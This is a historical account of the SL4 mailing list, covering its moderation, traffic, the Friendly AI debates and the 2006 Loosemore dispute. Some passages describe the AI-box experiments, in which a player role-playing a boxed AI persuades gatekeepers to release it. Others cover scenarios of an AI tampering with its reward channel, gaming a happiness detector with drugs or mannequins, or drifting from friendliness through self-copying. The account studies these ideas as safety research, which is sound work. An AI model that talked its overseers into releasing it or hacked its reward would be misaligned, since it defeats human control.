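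Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, replied that such a network could combine thousands of flashes of genius, but each would still have to come from a single human. He thought ideas were the easy part. Somebody also had to invent the technology and make sure that people used it as planned, which would be hard for a public network spread across the world. A superintelligence, he argued, could do all of this with one set of motives.

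Yudkowsky also doubted the network's judgment. Stiegler's version relied on "idea futures", a system in which people bet on which claims are true, so that those who judge well gain influence over later bets. Yudkowsky argued that if most of the money belonged to people with a blind prejudice against AI, the market would reflect their prejudice until they had lost enough of their money. He thought this would take several rounds of bets on questions of similar content and importance, with clear outcomes. To settle a question like Friendly AI, he thought, the network would have to break it down into its separate assumptions and deductions, and people would have to discuss and bet on each one. He thought it plausible that the result would then be better than the sum of the individual bettors' judgments.

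He then asked Bokov, "Wanna take this to SL4?" Neither was proposing a project or facing an immediate choice, and they disagreed partly about what sort of future would be safe to aim for. The Singularitarian list's ban on discussing whether a future is desirable would have stopped them. Its ban on discussing ethics would have hindered work on Friendly AI at least as much, because members could not get far in discussing which goals would be good for people without discussing what is good.

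In 2002 Yudkowsky called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and wrote that advanced topics usually took priority over revisiting the basics. Members were expected to start from the highest shock level, at which the Singularity no longer seems strange.

In October 2004 one of them applied this standard in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, dismissing speculation about the legal consequences of AI as "an SL3- topic", meaning level three or below. He reasoned that after a Singularity legal systems would be gone or unrecognizable. This is a good reason to ignore the law if the Singularity comes quickly, but the law matters a great deal if courts first have to deal with increasingly capable machines for several decades. Calling the subject SL3 did not settle how long that period would be.

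## How the list was moderated

In his February 2002 chat invitation, Yudkowsky called SL4 a "topic focus" list to warn visiting Extropians that the list's moderation might also apply in the chat room.

A moderator of a "topic focus" list can stop a message for its subject alone, without the complaint about the writer's behavior that a "free speech" list would require. Even a courteous and accurate explanation of the Singularity could be unwelcome on SL4, because most members had read one before. But Yudkowsky had said only that advanced topics were usually preferred, so a moderator had to use judgment.

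That judgment was harder than it sounds, because different kinds of people could raise a basic question: someone who asks what nanotechnology is, someone who repeats an objection that members believe they answered two years ago, and someone who thinks the members' answer was wrong and that much of their advanced discussion depends on it. Sending the first person elsewhere would do little harm, but sending the third away might do a great deal.

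### Who applied the rules

Yudkowsky owned the list and is the only moderator whose name can be confirmed. Some accounts call the moderators "list snipers" and their notices closing a thread "killthreads". There is no confirmation of who the snipers were, or whether they could remove members or only stop threads. There is also no confirmation of the exact posting rules, the warnings that came before a removal, any right of appeal, or the date and subject of any routine thread closure.

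On other lists where moderators killed threads, they let an argument run for a few messages, then declared it over and rejected further posts on the subject. People who still wanted to argue did so by private email. If SL4's killthreads worked in roughly this way, they were fairly gentle, since closing a thread stops a subject without punishing anyone. It does favour whoever posted last, and it wastes the effort of any member halfway through a careful reply.

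Members also put pressure on each other informally. In 2004, for example, one member dismissed a legal question as belonging to a lower shock level. A remark like that could end a discussion if enough people agreed, but anyone who disagreed could carry on.

Yudkowsky's own views on moderation are easier to establish. In November 2000, nine months after SL4 opened, the Extropians planned to put newcomers to their list through an approval procedure that required a physical address. Max More described it as a stop-gap against people who joined to cause trouble. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, predicted that the procedure would kill the list.

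This was a change from the previous year, when Yudkowsky had vetted every applicant to the Singularitarian list. But he valued the Extropians list as the place where futurists of all kinds met, which only worked if strangers could join. He thought the list needed either moderators "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have" or advanced filtering software that nobody had written yet. He also wanted someone to check each new poster's first five messages before they went out.

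The five-message rule is a sensible compromise. A physical address is not much use to a moderator, while five messages give some idea of whether a person can write and stay on topic. A patient troublemaker could still behave for five messages and then start causing trouble. If twenty newcomers began posting in a month, somebody would also have to read up to a hundred messages promptly, because a reply that waits two days for approval may arrive after everyone else has moved on. Whether Yudkowsky ever used the rule on SL4 is unconfirmed.

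Moderators can also screen people who are already members. In 2005 the administrators of the English Wikipedia's mailing list faced complaints that disruptive members made serious discussion difficult. According to *Mailing list moderation efforts hiked* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, they mostly chose to read the problem posters' messages before forwarding them, instead of banning the posters. Screening lets a member's acceptable messages reach the list, but the moderator has to read everything that person writes and becomes partly responsible for whatever gets through.

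### The chat room and the wiki

Yudkowsky announced SL4's first organised chat on a Friday evening, about 23 hours before it began. It took place on Internet Relay Chat, where everyone in a chat room sees each message as soon as it is sent. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not yet know whether real-time communication would need moderation "in the same way as email".

A chat room would probably need less moderation than a mailing list. A foolish remark in chat scrolls off the screen in a minute or two and takes up the time only of the people present, whereas a foolish email waits in every subscriber's inbox. A moderator also can't screen chat messages before everyone else reads them, and can only tell people to stop or throw them out.

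The Extropy Institute's web pages offered a program for joining its chats, but SL4's chat room was not in the menu, so visitors had to type its name. Yudkowsky had tried to set up an easier way in through his own website but had not got it working.

By 2004 SL4's chat room was open all the time. According to its web page, a dozen or more people were always there, and if the room was empty, there had probably just been a network fault. The room was "a lot less formal than the mailing list", and its hosts encouraged friendly chat. The page had a heading for etiquette, but the content of the rules is unconfirmed.

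People could therefore take small talk and beginners' questions to the chat room. A newcomer who asked there why anyone would worry about a superhuman AI might get an answer within a minute, without distracting people who subscribed to the list for something else. The answer might be poor, and it helped only the people present, so the next newcomer would have to ask again.

SL4 also used the room for scheduled events. One, held at 9 p.m. Atlanta time on a Wednesday in 2004, was a "wrap-up" of that year's Accelerating Change conference. A dozen people comparing impressions could easily exchange a hundred short remarks in an hour, which would be tiresome as email.

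The page referred visitors to the list's wiki, a website whose pages readers can edit, for details of scheduled chats. No other use of the wiki can be confirmed. Members could also have used it for recurring questions, by writing one good answer, improving it over time and sending each newcomer a link. Whether or not they did, one former subscriber later remembered the list as very repetitive and short of links and moderation, and suggested that somebody compile its best messages by category.

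That recollection is some evidence against the idea that SL4 was strictly policed, since this reader had wanted more moderation. But it is one person's view, and it is undated.

### What repetition costs

The main argument for moderating SL4 is that each message takes time from every reader. The exchanges in August 2006 between Yudkowsky and Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who was banned from SL4 that year, show how quickly this time adds up. On 26 August, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) reposted one of his earlier messages to the list. The post was part nine of a series and ran to well over a thousand words, including long quotations from Yudkowsky.

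Subscribers had probably already seen one passage in it four times. Loosemore wrote it, Yudkowsky quoted it in his reply, Loosemore quoted that reply, and Yudkowsky quoted the whole sequence the day before. Quoting is polite because it shows what a person is answering, but on a mailing list it lets two people who disagree fill everyone's inbox with the same paragraphs.

Beginners' questions build up in a similar way, even when nobody misbehaves. Suppose one newcomer a week asks whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, and five members reply. That comes to more than 300 messages a year on a single question. Each newcomer is being reasonable, and members who have answered the question many times tend to forget that it is new to the person asking. The members who know the most are likely to tire of it first, and once they stop replying, newcomers get worse answers.

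A list's narrow scope is also easier to defend when broader lists exist. People who wanted to debate the basics could do so on the Extropians list without leaving SL4. In June 2006, Bill Hibbard sent his side of a technical dispute with Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard 2006), to SL4 and three other lists, run for the World Transhumanist Association, the Extropy Institute and researchers working on general AI. If a moderator had closed the thread on SL4, the two men could have continued it on any of the others, with many of the same readers.

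### Deciding what counts as basic

The argument against the rule is that a group can use it to protect its own assumptions. If members treat a belief as settled, they can send away anyone who questions it for going over the basics, without finding out whether he is right. The dispute between Loosemore and Yudkowsky is a good test of this argument, because it began with something found in introductory books on the psychology of judgment.

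Yudkowsky had posted part of a book chapter on errors in human judgment. It described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They then had to say which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, for any two claims A and B,

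P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. It was relevant to SL4's usual subjects because forecasts often combine many claims, and each added claim can only lower the probability that the whole forecast comes true.

Loosemore thought the students might have been answering a different question. He argued that in ordinary conversation, someone who offers "bank teller" as an alternative to "bank teller and feminist" usually means a bank teller who is not a feminist. If the students understood it that way, their answer was sensible.

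He saw that this explanation did not cover every experiment. In another, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and a separate group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher figures, although the first description includes the second. Neither group saw the other's question, so neither could have read anything into the contrast. Loosemore suggested that the first group had not thought of earthquakes. That may well be true, but it means the students judged a flood's probability by the causes that came to mind, and their estimates were still inconsistent.

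Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, called Loosemore's reading of the Linda question an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that researchers had disproved many times. He named two books to start with and summed up his advice as "RTFM!", a programmers' abbreviation for "read the manual" with an expletive added.

Yudkowsky had a fair case on the psychology. Loosemore had tried a similar puzzle, which involved comparing strings of the letters G and R. He chose one of the longer strings because he was looking at the proportions of the two letters and didn't notice that another string was shorter. He offered this as evidence that irrationality was not the whole explanation. Yudkowsky answered that this was the standard result and had a standard explanation, which is that people judge how typical something looks when they should judge how probable it is. Someone who had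 read the literature would have recognised this, and the list could have avoided several long messages.

But Loosemore also suspected that the mental habits behind these errors were parts of something more powerful than calculating probabilities. An AI researcher who believed that thought should consist of such calculations might therefore dismiss the human mind as badly designed and overlook the evidence about how it works. His dispute over a textbook example had led to a question about how to build an AI, which was as advanced a topic as SL4 had.

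Yudkowsky answered part of this, agreeing that mental shortcuts are often useful and pointing out that one school of psychologists specialises in explaining why they evolved. He did not address what an AI designer might miss. A moderator who saw only an argument about the Linda problem could have closed the thread as elementary, which would also have ended its discussion of AI.

Telling a critic to read first also gives the critic work that the list would otherwise do, and he may have to get through two thick academic books before sending one email. That is reasonable if the books contain the answer, but other subscribers can't tell whether they do without reading them too, and until then they have to rely on whichever person they trust more. Loosemore replied with credentials, naming eleven researchers he had talked with, criticised or believed to be on his side. Yudkowsky looked up two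 of them, saw no sign that they had worked on these biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed, though two names out of eleven is a small sample for that conclusion.

### The owner as a party to disputes

Yudkowsky wrote that message as a participant. He signed it, as he usually did, as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, and threatened no action. He told Loosemore in front of the whole list that Loosemore was "rather ignorant and rather unaware of it". From an ordinary subscriber this would only have been rude, but because Yudkowsky owned the list, Loosemore could not be sure whether he was in an argument or receiving a warning, and members who half agreed with Loosemore had a reason to keep quiet.

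Critics could challenge Yudkowsky on SL4 about his own work, as Hibbard's messages show. Two months before the argument over Linda, Yudkowsky had claimed that a problem affected supervised learning and reinforcement in general, the methods Hibbard's AI proposal relied on. Hibbard told him flatly that he had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky owned the list, and his involvement did not stop that debate, but readers cannot tell from it how many people decided against starting one.

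Other lists had the same difficulty. Stevan Harnad moderated a forum about free online access to research and was also a leading campaigner for such access. In October 2008 he thought a contributor was accusing him of withholding a message. Another member, Andy Powell, explained that the man was mainly complaining that Harnad had summarised his arguments incorrectly, and had then remarked that the roles of moderator and "prime activist" were not always easy to combine. Harnad (2008) replied in *Re: Nihil obstat* that every poster, "whether moderator or not", had the right to summarise and criticise other people's messages as that poster understood them.

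Harnad was right that a moderator should be able to argue like anybody else. But if he misunderstands someone, that person needs his permission to correct him in front of the same readers. Even if he always gives it, people who can't see what he rejects have to trust that he does.

An owner can avoid much of this suspicion by letting somebody else decide disputes that involve him. The Extropians had their appeal panel. A list sniper could have done a similar job on SL4 whenever Yudkowsky was part of the argument, if the sniper was willing to rule against him and Yudkowsky let the ruling stand.

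## The busiest years, 2000 to 2006

SL4's members sent roughly 16,000 messages between February 2000 and August 2006. The estimate comes from the archive, where message numbers mostly rise with the date. Number 9,898, from a member named Michael Wilson, dates from 1 October 2004. Number 14,748 dates from 3 May 2006 and number 15,789 from 25 August 2006. If the numbers run without a break from 6 February 2000, they give these averages:

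| Period | Messages | Months | Messages a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2000 to October 2004 | 9,898 | 55.8 | 177 |
| October 2004 to May 2006 | 4,850 | 19.1 | 254 |
| May to August 2006 | 1,041 | 3.75 | 278 |

The first average is the least reliable because the count leaves out at least some of the earliest mail, which is numbered much higher. If the main sequence began six months after the list opened, the first average would be about 199. The other two averages depend only on the numbering having no large gaps after 2004.

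The list was also unusually busy for part of 2002, which the averages don't show. *Novamente goal system*, a message from March, is number 3,146, and a message from July is number 4,935, so members were sending between 360 and 590 messages a month, depending on the exact days. That is more than in any later period that these numbers cover. An older copy of the archive, which restarted its numbering each month, supports this. On the evening of 6 July, *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) linked to July's message 98, which implies about sixteen messages a day.

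Traffic then fell, averaging fewer than 200 messages a month until the autumn of 2004. Most of the later growth came after September 2005, and the list averaged about 325 messages a month over the next eight months. Even in July 2002, SL4 had less than a third of the daily traffic that the Extropians list had in 1999, so a determined member could probably read everything.

### Would a friendly AI stay friendly?

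Ben Goertzel was the chief technology officer of Webmind, a company building an AI, so he had practical reasons to care about Yudkowsky's ideas. By October 2000 the two had exchanged comments on SL4 about Friendly AI. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that he and Goertzel were putting off the harder discussion until each had read the other's latest design documents.

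Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that became more intelligent slowly and worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely. He hoped to persuade Goertzel, or at least to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the rapid case. They could then work on the same precautions even if they still disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

Goertzel (2001) kept copies of a later round in his online diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*. He marked the messages as sent to "sysopmind", the name of the website that hosted SL4's page, and mentioned "members of this list", so the messages almost certainly went to SL4.

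He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's draft. He expected AIs to be far healthier mentally than humans, because they would not have evolved among predators or fought for mates, and they could inspect their own minds and remove what they disliked. But he doubted they would stay friendly. Most people find other people more interesting than animals, and he thought most AIs would likewise find other AIs more interesting than people. They would not want to kill anyone, but "friendliness to humans" might end up as number 5,347 on their list of priorities.

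His second argument came from his experiments with genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by copying, varying and selecting candidates. In his experience the starting point hardly mattered, because the population drifted towards the kinds of solution that were easiest to reach and hardest to leave. If AIs could become indifferent to humans more easily than friendly, they would eventually do so, however their makers had designed the first ones.

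Yudkowsky asked what would cause this drift, since evolution requires imperfect copying. He asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, and why it would let the part that kept it friendly change in the copy. Goertzel answered with an imaginary AI, number 74, which thinks of a change that might make it smarter but cannot predict all the effects. It is afraid of damaging itself, so it makes a modified copy to see what happens. He agreed that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would probably want their offspring to be friendly, but he doubted that the 99th generation would still want this.

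The genetic algorithms were weaker evidence than Goertzel thought, because the candidates in such a program do not choose their own mutations. A Friendly AI could refuse any change that it expected to weaken its friendliness. AI number 74 was a better argument, because that AI cannot tell what a change will do. In that case, whether friendliness lasts depends largely on how well an AI can predict how its altered copy will behave, and neither man had evidence about that.

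Goertzel and Yudkowsky also differed on how friendliness should fit among an AI's goals. Goertzel treated it as one goal among many, each with a weight that could shrink. Yudkowsky wanted it to be the top goal, with the AI pursuing others only because they served it, so that none could compete with it.

In April 2001, Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI*, which Goertzel had been waiting for. It had begun as a small part of "Coding a Transhuman AI", but by the time Yudkowsky announced it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of that work. In a blurb, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

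The exchange seems to have influenced Goertzel's work. By March 2002 the plans for Novamente, his next AI system, included a goal called "MaximizeFriendliness", and *Novamente goal system* described Yudkowsky's worry about self-modifying AI as very reasonable. But Goertzel did not adopt the whole theory. In an essay from about the same time, he proposed a different arrangement of values, a "dual network", which he thought more likely to survive repeated self-modification.

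### The AI-box experiments

A common proposal for making superhuman AI safe was to seal it in a computer that could communicate only by text with its makers, who would let it out once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky usually answered that the AI would talk them into letting it out too early. People replied that they could always say no.

In March 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this with Nathan Russell. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with Yudkowsky playing the AI and Russell the gatekeeper who could release it. If Russell still refused at the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. Russell let him out. In July David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list, tried the same test for $20 and also let him out.

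These two tests had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky published a fuller protocol afterwards. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats, and could not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that would release the AI. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or refusing to listen to reason. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, the AI player could declare that the AI had provided one. Yudkowsky wrote that he had followed the AI's half of the rules in both tests, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half.

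Neither player could reveal what they had said without the other's consent. On the Extropians list, a member called Zero Powers asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want readers to say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." He reasoned that readers would find it harder to believe it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had changed the gatekeeper's mind.

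Two releases are enough to show that some people who expect to hold firm will not. The tests support a stronger conclusion about superhuman AI, which should be at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky. But nobody outside the chat could tell how firmly the gatekeepers had believed in the box beforehand. Hal Finney suggested that other people first question each gatekeeper in public and give him reasons to keep the AI locked up, so that a change of mind would be more impressive. Yudkowsky added this suggestion to his page, where he also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

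He later wrote that he had played three more games for stakes of up to thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Justin Corwin, another SL4 member, ran his own experiments and reported them to the list with a partial transcript. The number of experiments he ran and their outcomes are unconfirmed.

Years later, people on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase were still arguing about the tests. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread started by Byzantine Laser, a poster called Arenamontanus linked to a July 2002 SL4 message as a report that somebody else had succeeded too. Whether that person was Corwin is also unconfirmed. Another poster doubted that the original games had happened as described, since there were no logs to check.

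Arenamontanus passed on a better objection from a colleague. Real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, but few get out that way because guards work within a system that checks their decisions and punishes disloyalty. Yudkowsky's protocol gave one gatekeeper sole power to open the box. He listed committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try, but said he did not have time to try it himself.

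The tests were an odd way to settle an argument on a mailing list. The challenges and results appeared on SL4, but the persuasion took place elsewhere, so members who disagreed with the outcome had no reasoning to respond to.

### Bill Hibbard's critique, May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin and had written a book on superintelligent machines, sent SL4 and a list for AI researchers his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He argued first that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had ignored politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" and to be given their owners' values, which were profit for companies and political and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement, working through an elected government and a regulator, could force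 those owners to protect everyone else.

His other points were more technical:

- The guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined.
- An AI would need to be superintelligent already to work out what friendliness meant, and the institute had not said which values should guide its learning until then.
- The institute's model of intelligence relied on Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence, and gave too small a part to learning from experience.

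The first two also supported his political argument, because a company could fill any gap in the definitions to suit itself.

Yudkowsky replied just after midnight. He thought there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could choose fair ones, and anyone who did not know how would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they intended. He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics. They included the ideas that AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals, that no single AI will suddenly improve itself far beyond the rest, and that a government employee could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. He did concede that the undefined terms were a problem, calling his theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing that this was alarming.

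Hibbard answered the next day that he did not hold several of these assumptions. He said he had never claimed that safe AI would be easy or that its owners' goals would be short-term, and added that officials regulated nuclear power although that was not simple either. He proposed that an AI start with simple measures of human happiness as its values and develop them through learning, as a baby's pleasure in warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

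Durant Schoon joined in, defending the guidelines as a design for minds that would derive their own values. Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values. On 21 May Samantha Atkins objected to Hibbard's trust in the public, writing that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

Two days later Goertzel suggested that the two sides disagreed mainly about speed. Some members expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI with a radically new design improves itself very quickly. Others expected a "soft takeoff", in which people approach true AI gradually and have time for regulation and peer review. He thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards available in a soft takeoff, while much of what the institute said applied to a hard one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

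Hibbard took this up on 26 May in a long message that tried to bring the scattered threads together. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, with years or decades more before the Singularity. His main reason was that no current project was making real progress on connecting words to experience. He argued that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses until it had connected the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of a horse.

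Hibbard then answered nine objections. One was that regulation would slow down the honest projects and let a secret one win. He replied that a secret project would have to hide its computers and its designers, while the government could pay for a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His reply is persuasive if dangerous AI needs a huge computer, but much less so if a few people with a good idea can build it on ordinary machines.

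Goertzel's diagnosis therefore explained a good deal, but not everything. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation" in enough detail to enforce, and said that every previous supporter of AI regulation had failed to do so. Hibbard sent a draft on 29 May. It required any machine that could learn and could perform at least N operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial value. Software trained by experts in human behaviour would measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N might be 10^15. That was 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear.

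To stop people from combining many weaker chips, he proposed building a detector into any chip faster than a thousandth or ten-thousandth of N, which by his value of N meant 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. The chips would shut down if a large cluster of them worked together on one problem without an inspection certificate. He admitted that enforcement was hard and that professionals would need to improve the plan.

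Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later that an AI with that value could satisfy it by drugging people, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The design would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace humans. The speed of takeoff matters less to this objection than Goertzel's diagnosis implied, because a slowly improving AI could also become that powerful. He added that democracy had "known bugs", and that Hibbard had just demonstrated a fatal one.

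Hibbard thought the mannequins made sense only for a stupid machine. An intelligent one would build a model of the world that linked happiness to family, food, friends and freedom. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This shows how an AI might come to understand happiness, but not why it would pursue happiness rather than whatever made the detector register it. Hibbard already cared about his wife, and his regulation would not necessarily make a machine care in a similar way. He argued more convincingly that the same objection could be made to any definition tied to things a machine can observe, and that leaving the goal undefined gave designers a loophole. Yudkowsky had no finished definition to offer instead.

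They settled neither question. Hibbard wrote that people would have to decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about learned values in 2006. Hibbard's website preserves much of the thread but presents it from his point of view. He chose extracts from Yudkowsky and Atkins to illustrate what he called contempt for the general public, and compared the debate to arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

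### A technical definition, January 2005

*Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 21 January 2005) described what a finished theory of Friendly AI would have to contain. Yudkowsky defined friendliness as an "invariant" (a property that stays true through every change) that a self-improving AI could be proven to obey. With such a proof, Goertzel's AI number 74 would not need to copy itself without assurance that the copy would turn out well.

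Yudkowsky immediately pointed out that a proof might not help. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Suppose designers built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel", which they might think of as a big green button attached to the machine. The AI could redefine the channel as a counter in its own memory and keep increasing it. The theorem would still be true, but the designers would have "proved something unhelpful". Even if the AI kept to the intended channel, it would reorganise everything within its reach to protect the reward, without regard for human lives.

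He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably keep.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

The first two are mathematical, while the third concerns the gap between what programmers mean and what they write. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had created it, including its fallible programmers, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He would accept about 90% confidence in that check, but he wanted near certainty about the machinery. He cited as a model for the machinery a design by Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, for a molecular computer part with a failure probability of 10^-64. He admitted he was still trying to work out how the AI could make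 the check.

The message opened with a warning that it would make no sense to anyone who had not read another of his essays. Hibbard, who had complained in 2003 about the lack of rigorous standards, acknowledged that the newer work no longer relied on words like "good" and "mistaken". But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the proof would run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved.

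The theorem does not show that the statement Yudkowsky needed is one of them. He had also allowed for some limits on proof, suggesting that the AI might prove itself stable by assuming that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Hibbard also used an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, which many logicians reject, to suggest that such an AI would be less capable than humans. His complaint that the institute had published no details of the plan was stronger. Without an example of a suitable invariant, readers could not judge whether the four problems were merely hard or impossible.

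### Arguing by email

Email suited Hibbard and Yudkowsky in some ways. Each could quote the exact sentence he disputed, and Hibbard could correct a misreading a day after Yudkowsky made it. A demand for a specific regulation led to a proposal within three days, and an objection to the proposal followed the same afternoon. Each step would have taken months in a journal.

Sentence-by-sentence replies tended to multiply the disputes. Hibbard's four points became six assumptions, then several threads, then nine objections, and members were still discussing draft regulations for computer chips under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". Nobody had the job of recording what the two sides had agreed on. A moderator could close a thread, but that would not have produced a summary, and Hibbard's own summary was bound to favour his side.

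Michael Wilson's message of October 2004 had a similar problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sent the list an essay, begun in 2001, on how evolution among advanced minds could lead to terrible futures. In one email, Wilson praised the essay and then answered at least seven other people on subjects including consciousness, free will, faster-than-light travel and whether morality is objective. He also warned that anyone who used evolutionary methods to build a general AI would "hopelessly break" whatever kept it friendly. The warning bore directly on the argument between Goertzel and Yudkowsky, but readers would have had to find it in a very long message titled "Re: The Future of Human Evolution".

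Members put up with this partly because of who else was reading. In September 2005, Justin Corwin moved a discussion of AI design to SL4 from another list because he wanted to include SL4's "wider readership" (Corwin 2005, *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*). On the other list, Wilson had been arguing that large teams were of doubtful value for building an AI.

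## Quarrels and the ban of Richard Loosemore in 2006

Richard Loosemore's removal in August 2006 is the best-documented ban in SL4's history. The quarrel behind it started that spring in a thread called "Anti-singularity spam", where members were discussing whether they could fairly criticise the forecasts of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had popularised the Singularity. Yudkowsky posted part of a chapter he was writing for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom was editing. The excerpt dealt with the conjunction fallacy and used the Linda problem as its main example.

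On 3 May, Loosemore (2006) answered in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that the students had probably taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. He suggested preventing this by stating that nobody knew whether Linda was a feminist. He offered his reading only as a possible explanation, and wrote that somebody would have to test it, or that maybe "somebody already did do the experiment".

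Loosemore cared more about what this meant for forecasting. He agreed that members should correct any futurist who combined probabilities wrongly. But he thought many futurists were listing trends that might each contribute to an outcome, or giving several partly independent arguments for it. In his view, the conjunction rule was the wrong test for such forecasts.

Suppose a futurist cites faster computers, brain scanning and better learning software as reasons to expect human-level AI, and each has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. The chance of AI is 12.5% if it needs all three and 87.5% if any one is enough. Loosemore was right that a critic has to know which the futurist means. But he also thought it "churlish" to attack such arguments for not combining their probabilities properly, even though a futurist who never says which case applies has not given a forecast that anyone can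 check.

### What psychologists had found about Linda

Tversky and Kahneman had already considered the same misreading and tested almost the same remedy in their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy. They gave one group of students the statement that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share who judged the feminist bank teller more probable fell from 85% to 57%. So the misreading probably explains some of the errors, but more than half of the students still made the mistake when the wording ruled out that reading.

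Tversky and Kahneman also asked doctors to judge how likely a patient with a given illness was to have various symptoms. Most rated an unusual symptom as less likely than the same symptom combined with a typical one. The researchers then asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a single symptom to mean the patient's only symptom, which is the medical equivalent of Loosemore's reading. Sixty said they had not.

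A third test used no descriptions of people. Students imagined a die with four green faces and two red ones, and bet on which string of colours would turn up in a series of rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer string contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer string, apparently because it has more green and so looks more typical of the die. This result is hard to explain by a conversational habit about bank tellers. It comes from the same G and R puzzle that Loosemore tried and got wrong.

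Yudkowsky had mentioned some of this work in his draft, but not the versions most relevant to Loosemore's objection. He explained that the original questionnaire hid the two statements about Linda among six others, and that removing the six made no difference. He also quoted Tversky and Kahneman's description of their studies as "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations". A reader who had only the draft could reasonably wonder whether they had thought of rewording "bank teller".

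Other psychologists disagreed with Tversky and Kahneman about what the errors meant. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, including Ralph Hertwig, pointed out that in everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and a story about a feminist bank teller is more believable than one about a bank teller who seems nothing like Linda. They recommended asking instead how many of a hundred women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. Far fewer people break the rule when asked this way. One reader of *Conjunction Controversy or How They Nail It Down*, a later LessWrong post on these experiments, had learned the same lesson from Gigerenzer's popular book *Gut Feelings* and thought the Linda experiment was a bad one.

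The dispute was still open in 2001, five years before Loosemore joined it. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes an "adversarial collaboration" in which Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on tests to settle their disagreement and ran them with an arbiter's help. Hertwig claimed that the conjunction error disappears when questions ask about frequencies.

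Yudkowsky was right that Loosemore's reading was old, that psychologists had tested it and found it insufficient, and that Loosemore should have looked for their work. But he overstated his case by presenting his summary as simply the conclusion of an experimental science. Loosemore's broader claim, that the errors come from mental habits that are sensible in ordinary life, was close to what Gigerenzer had been arguing in print for years.

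### From the August reply to the ban

Yudkowsky's long reply came on 25 August, nearly four months after Loosemore's first message. In the message Yudkowsky was answering, Loosemore mentions reading about the conjunction fallacy "in the last week", so he may well have written it in May. The reason Yudkowsky returned to it in August is unconfirmed.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would not accuse Loosemore of "bluffing", because he thought Loosemore knew too little to realise that his own reading lay outside the field. This was insulting, but it was a charge of ignorance, not dishonesty.

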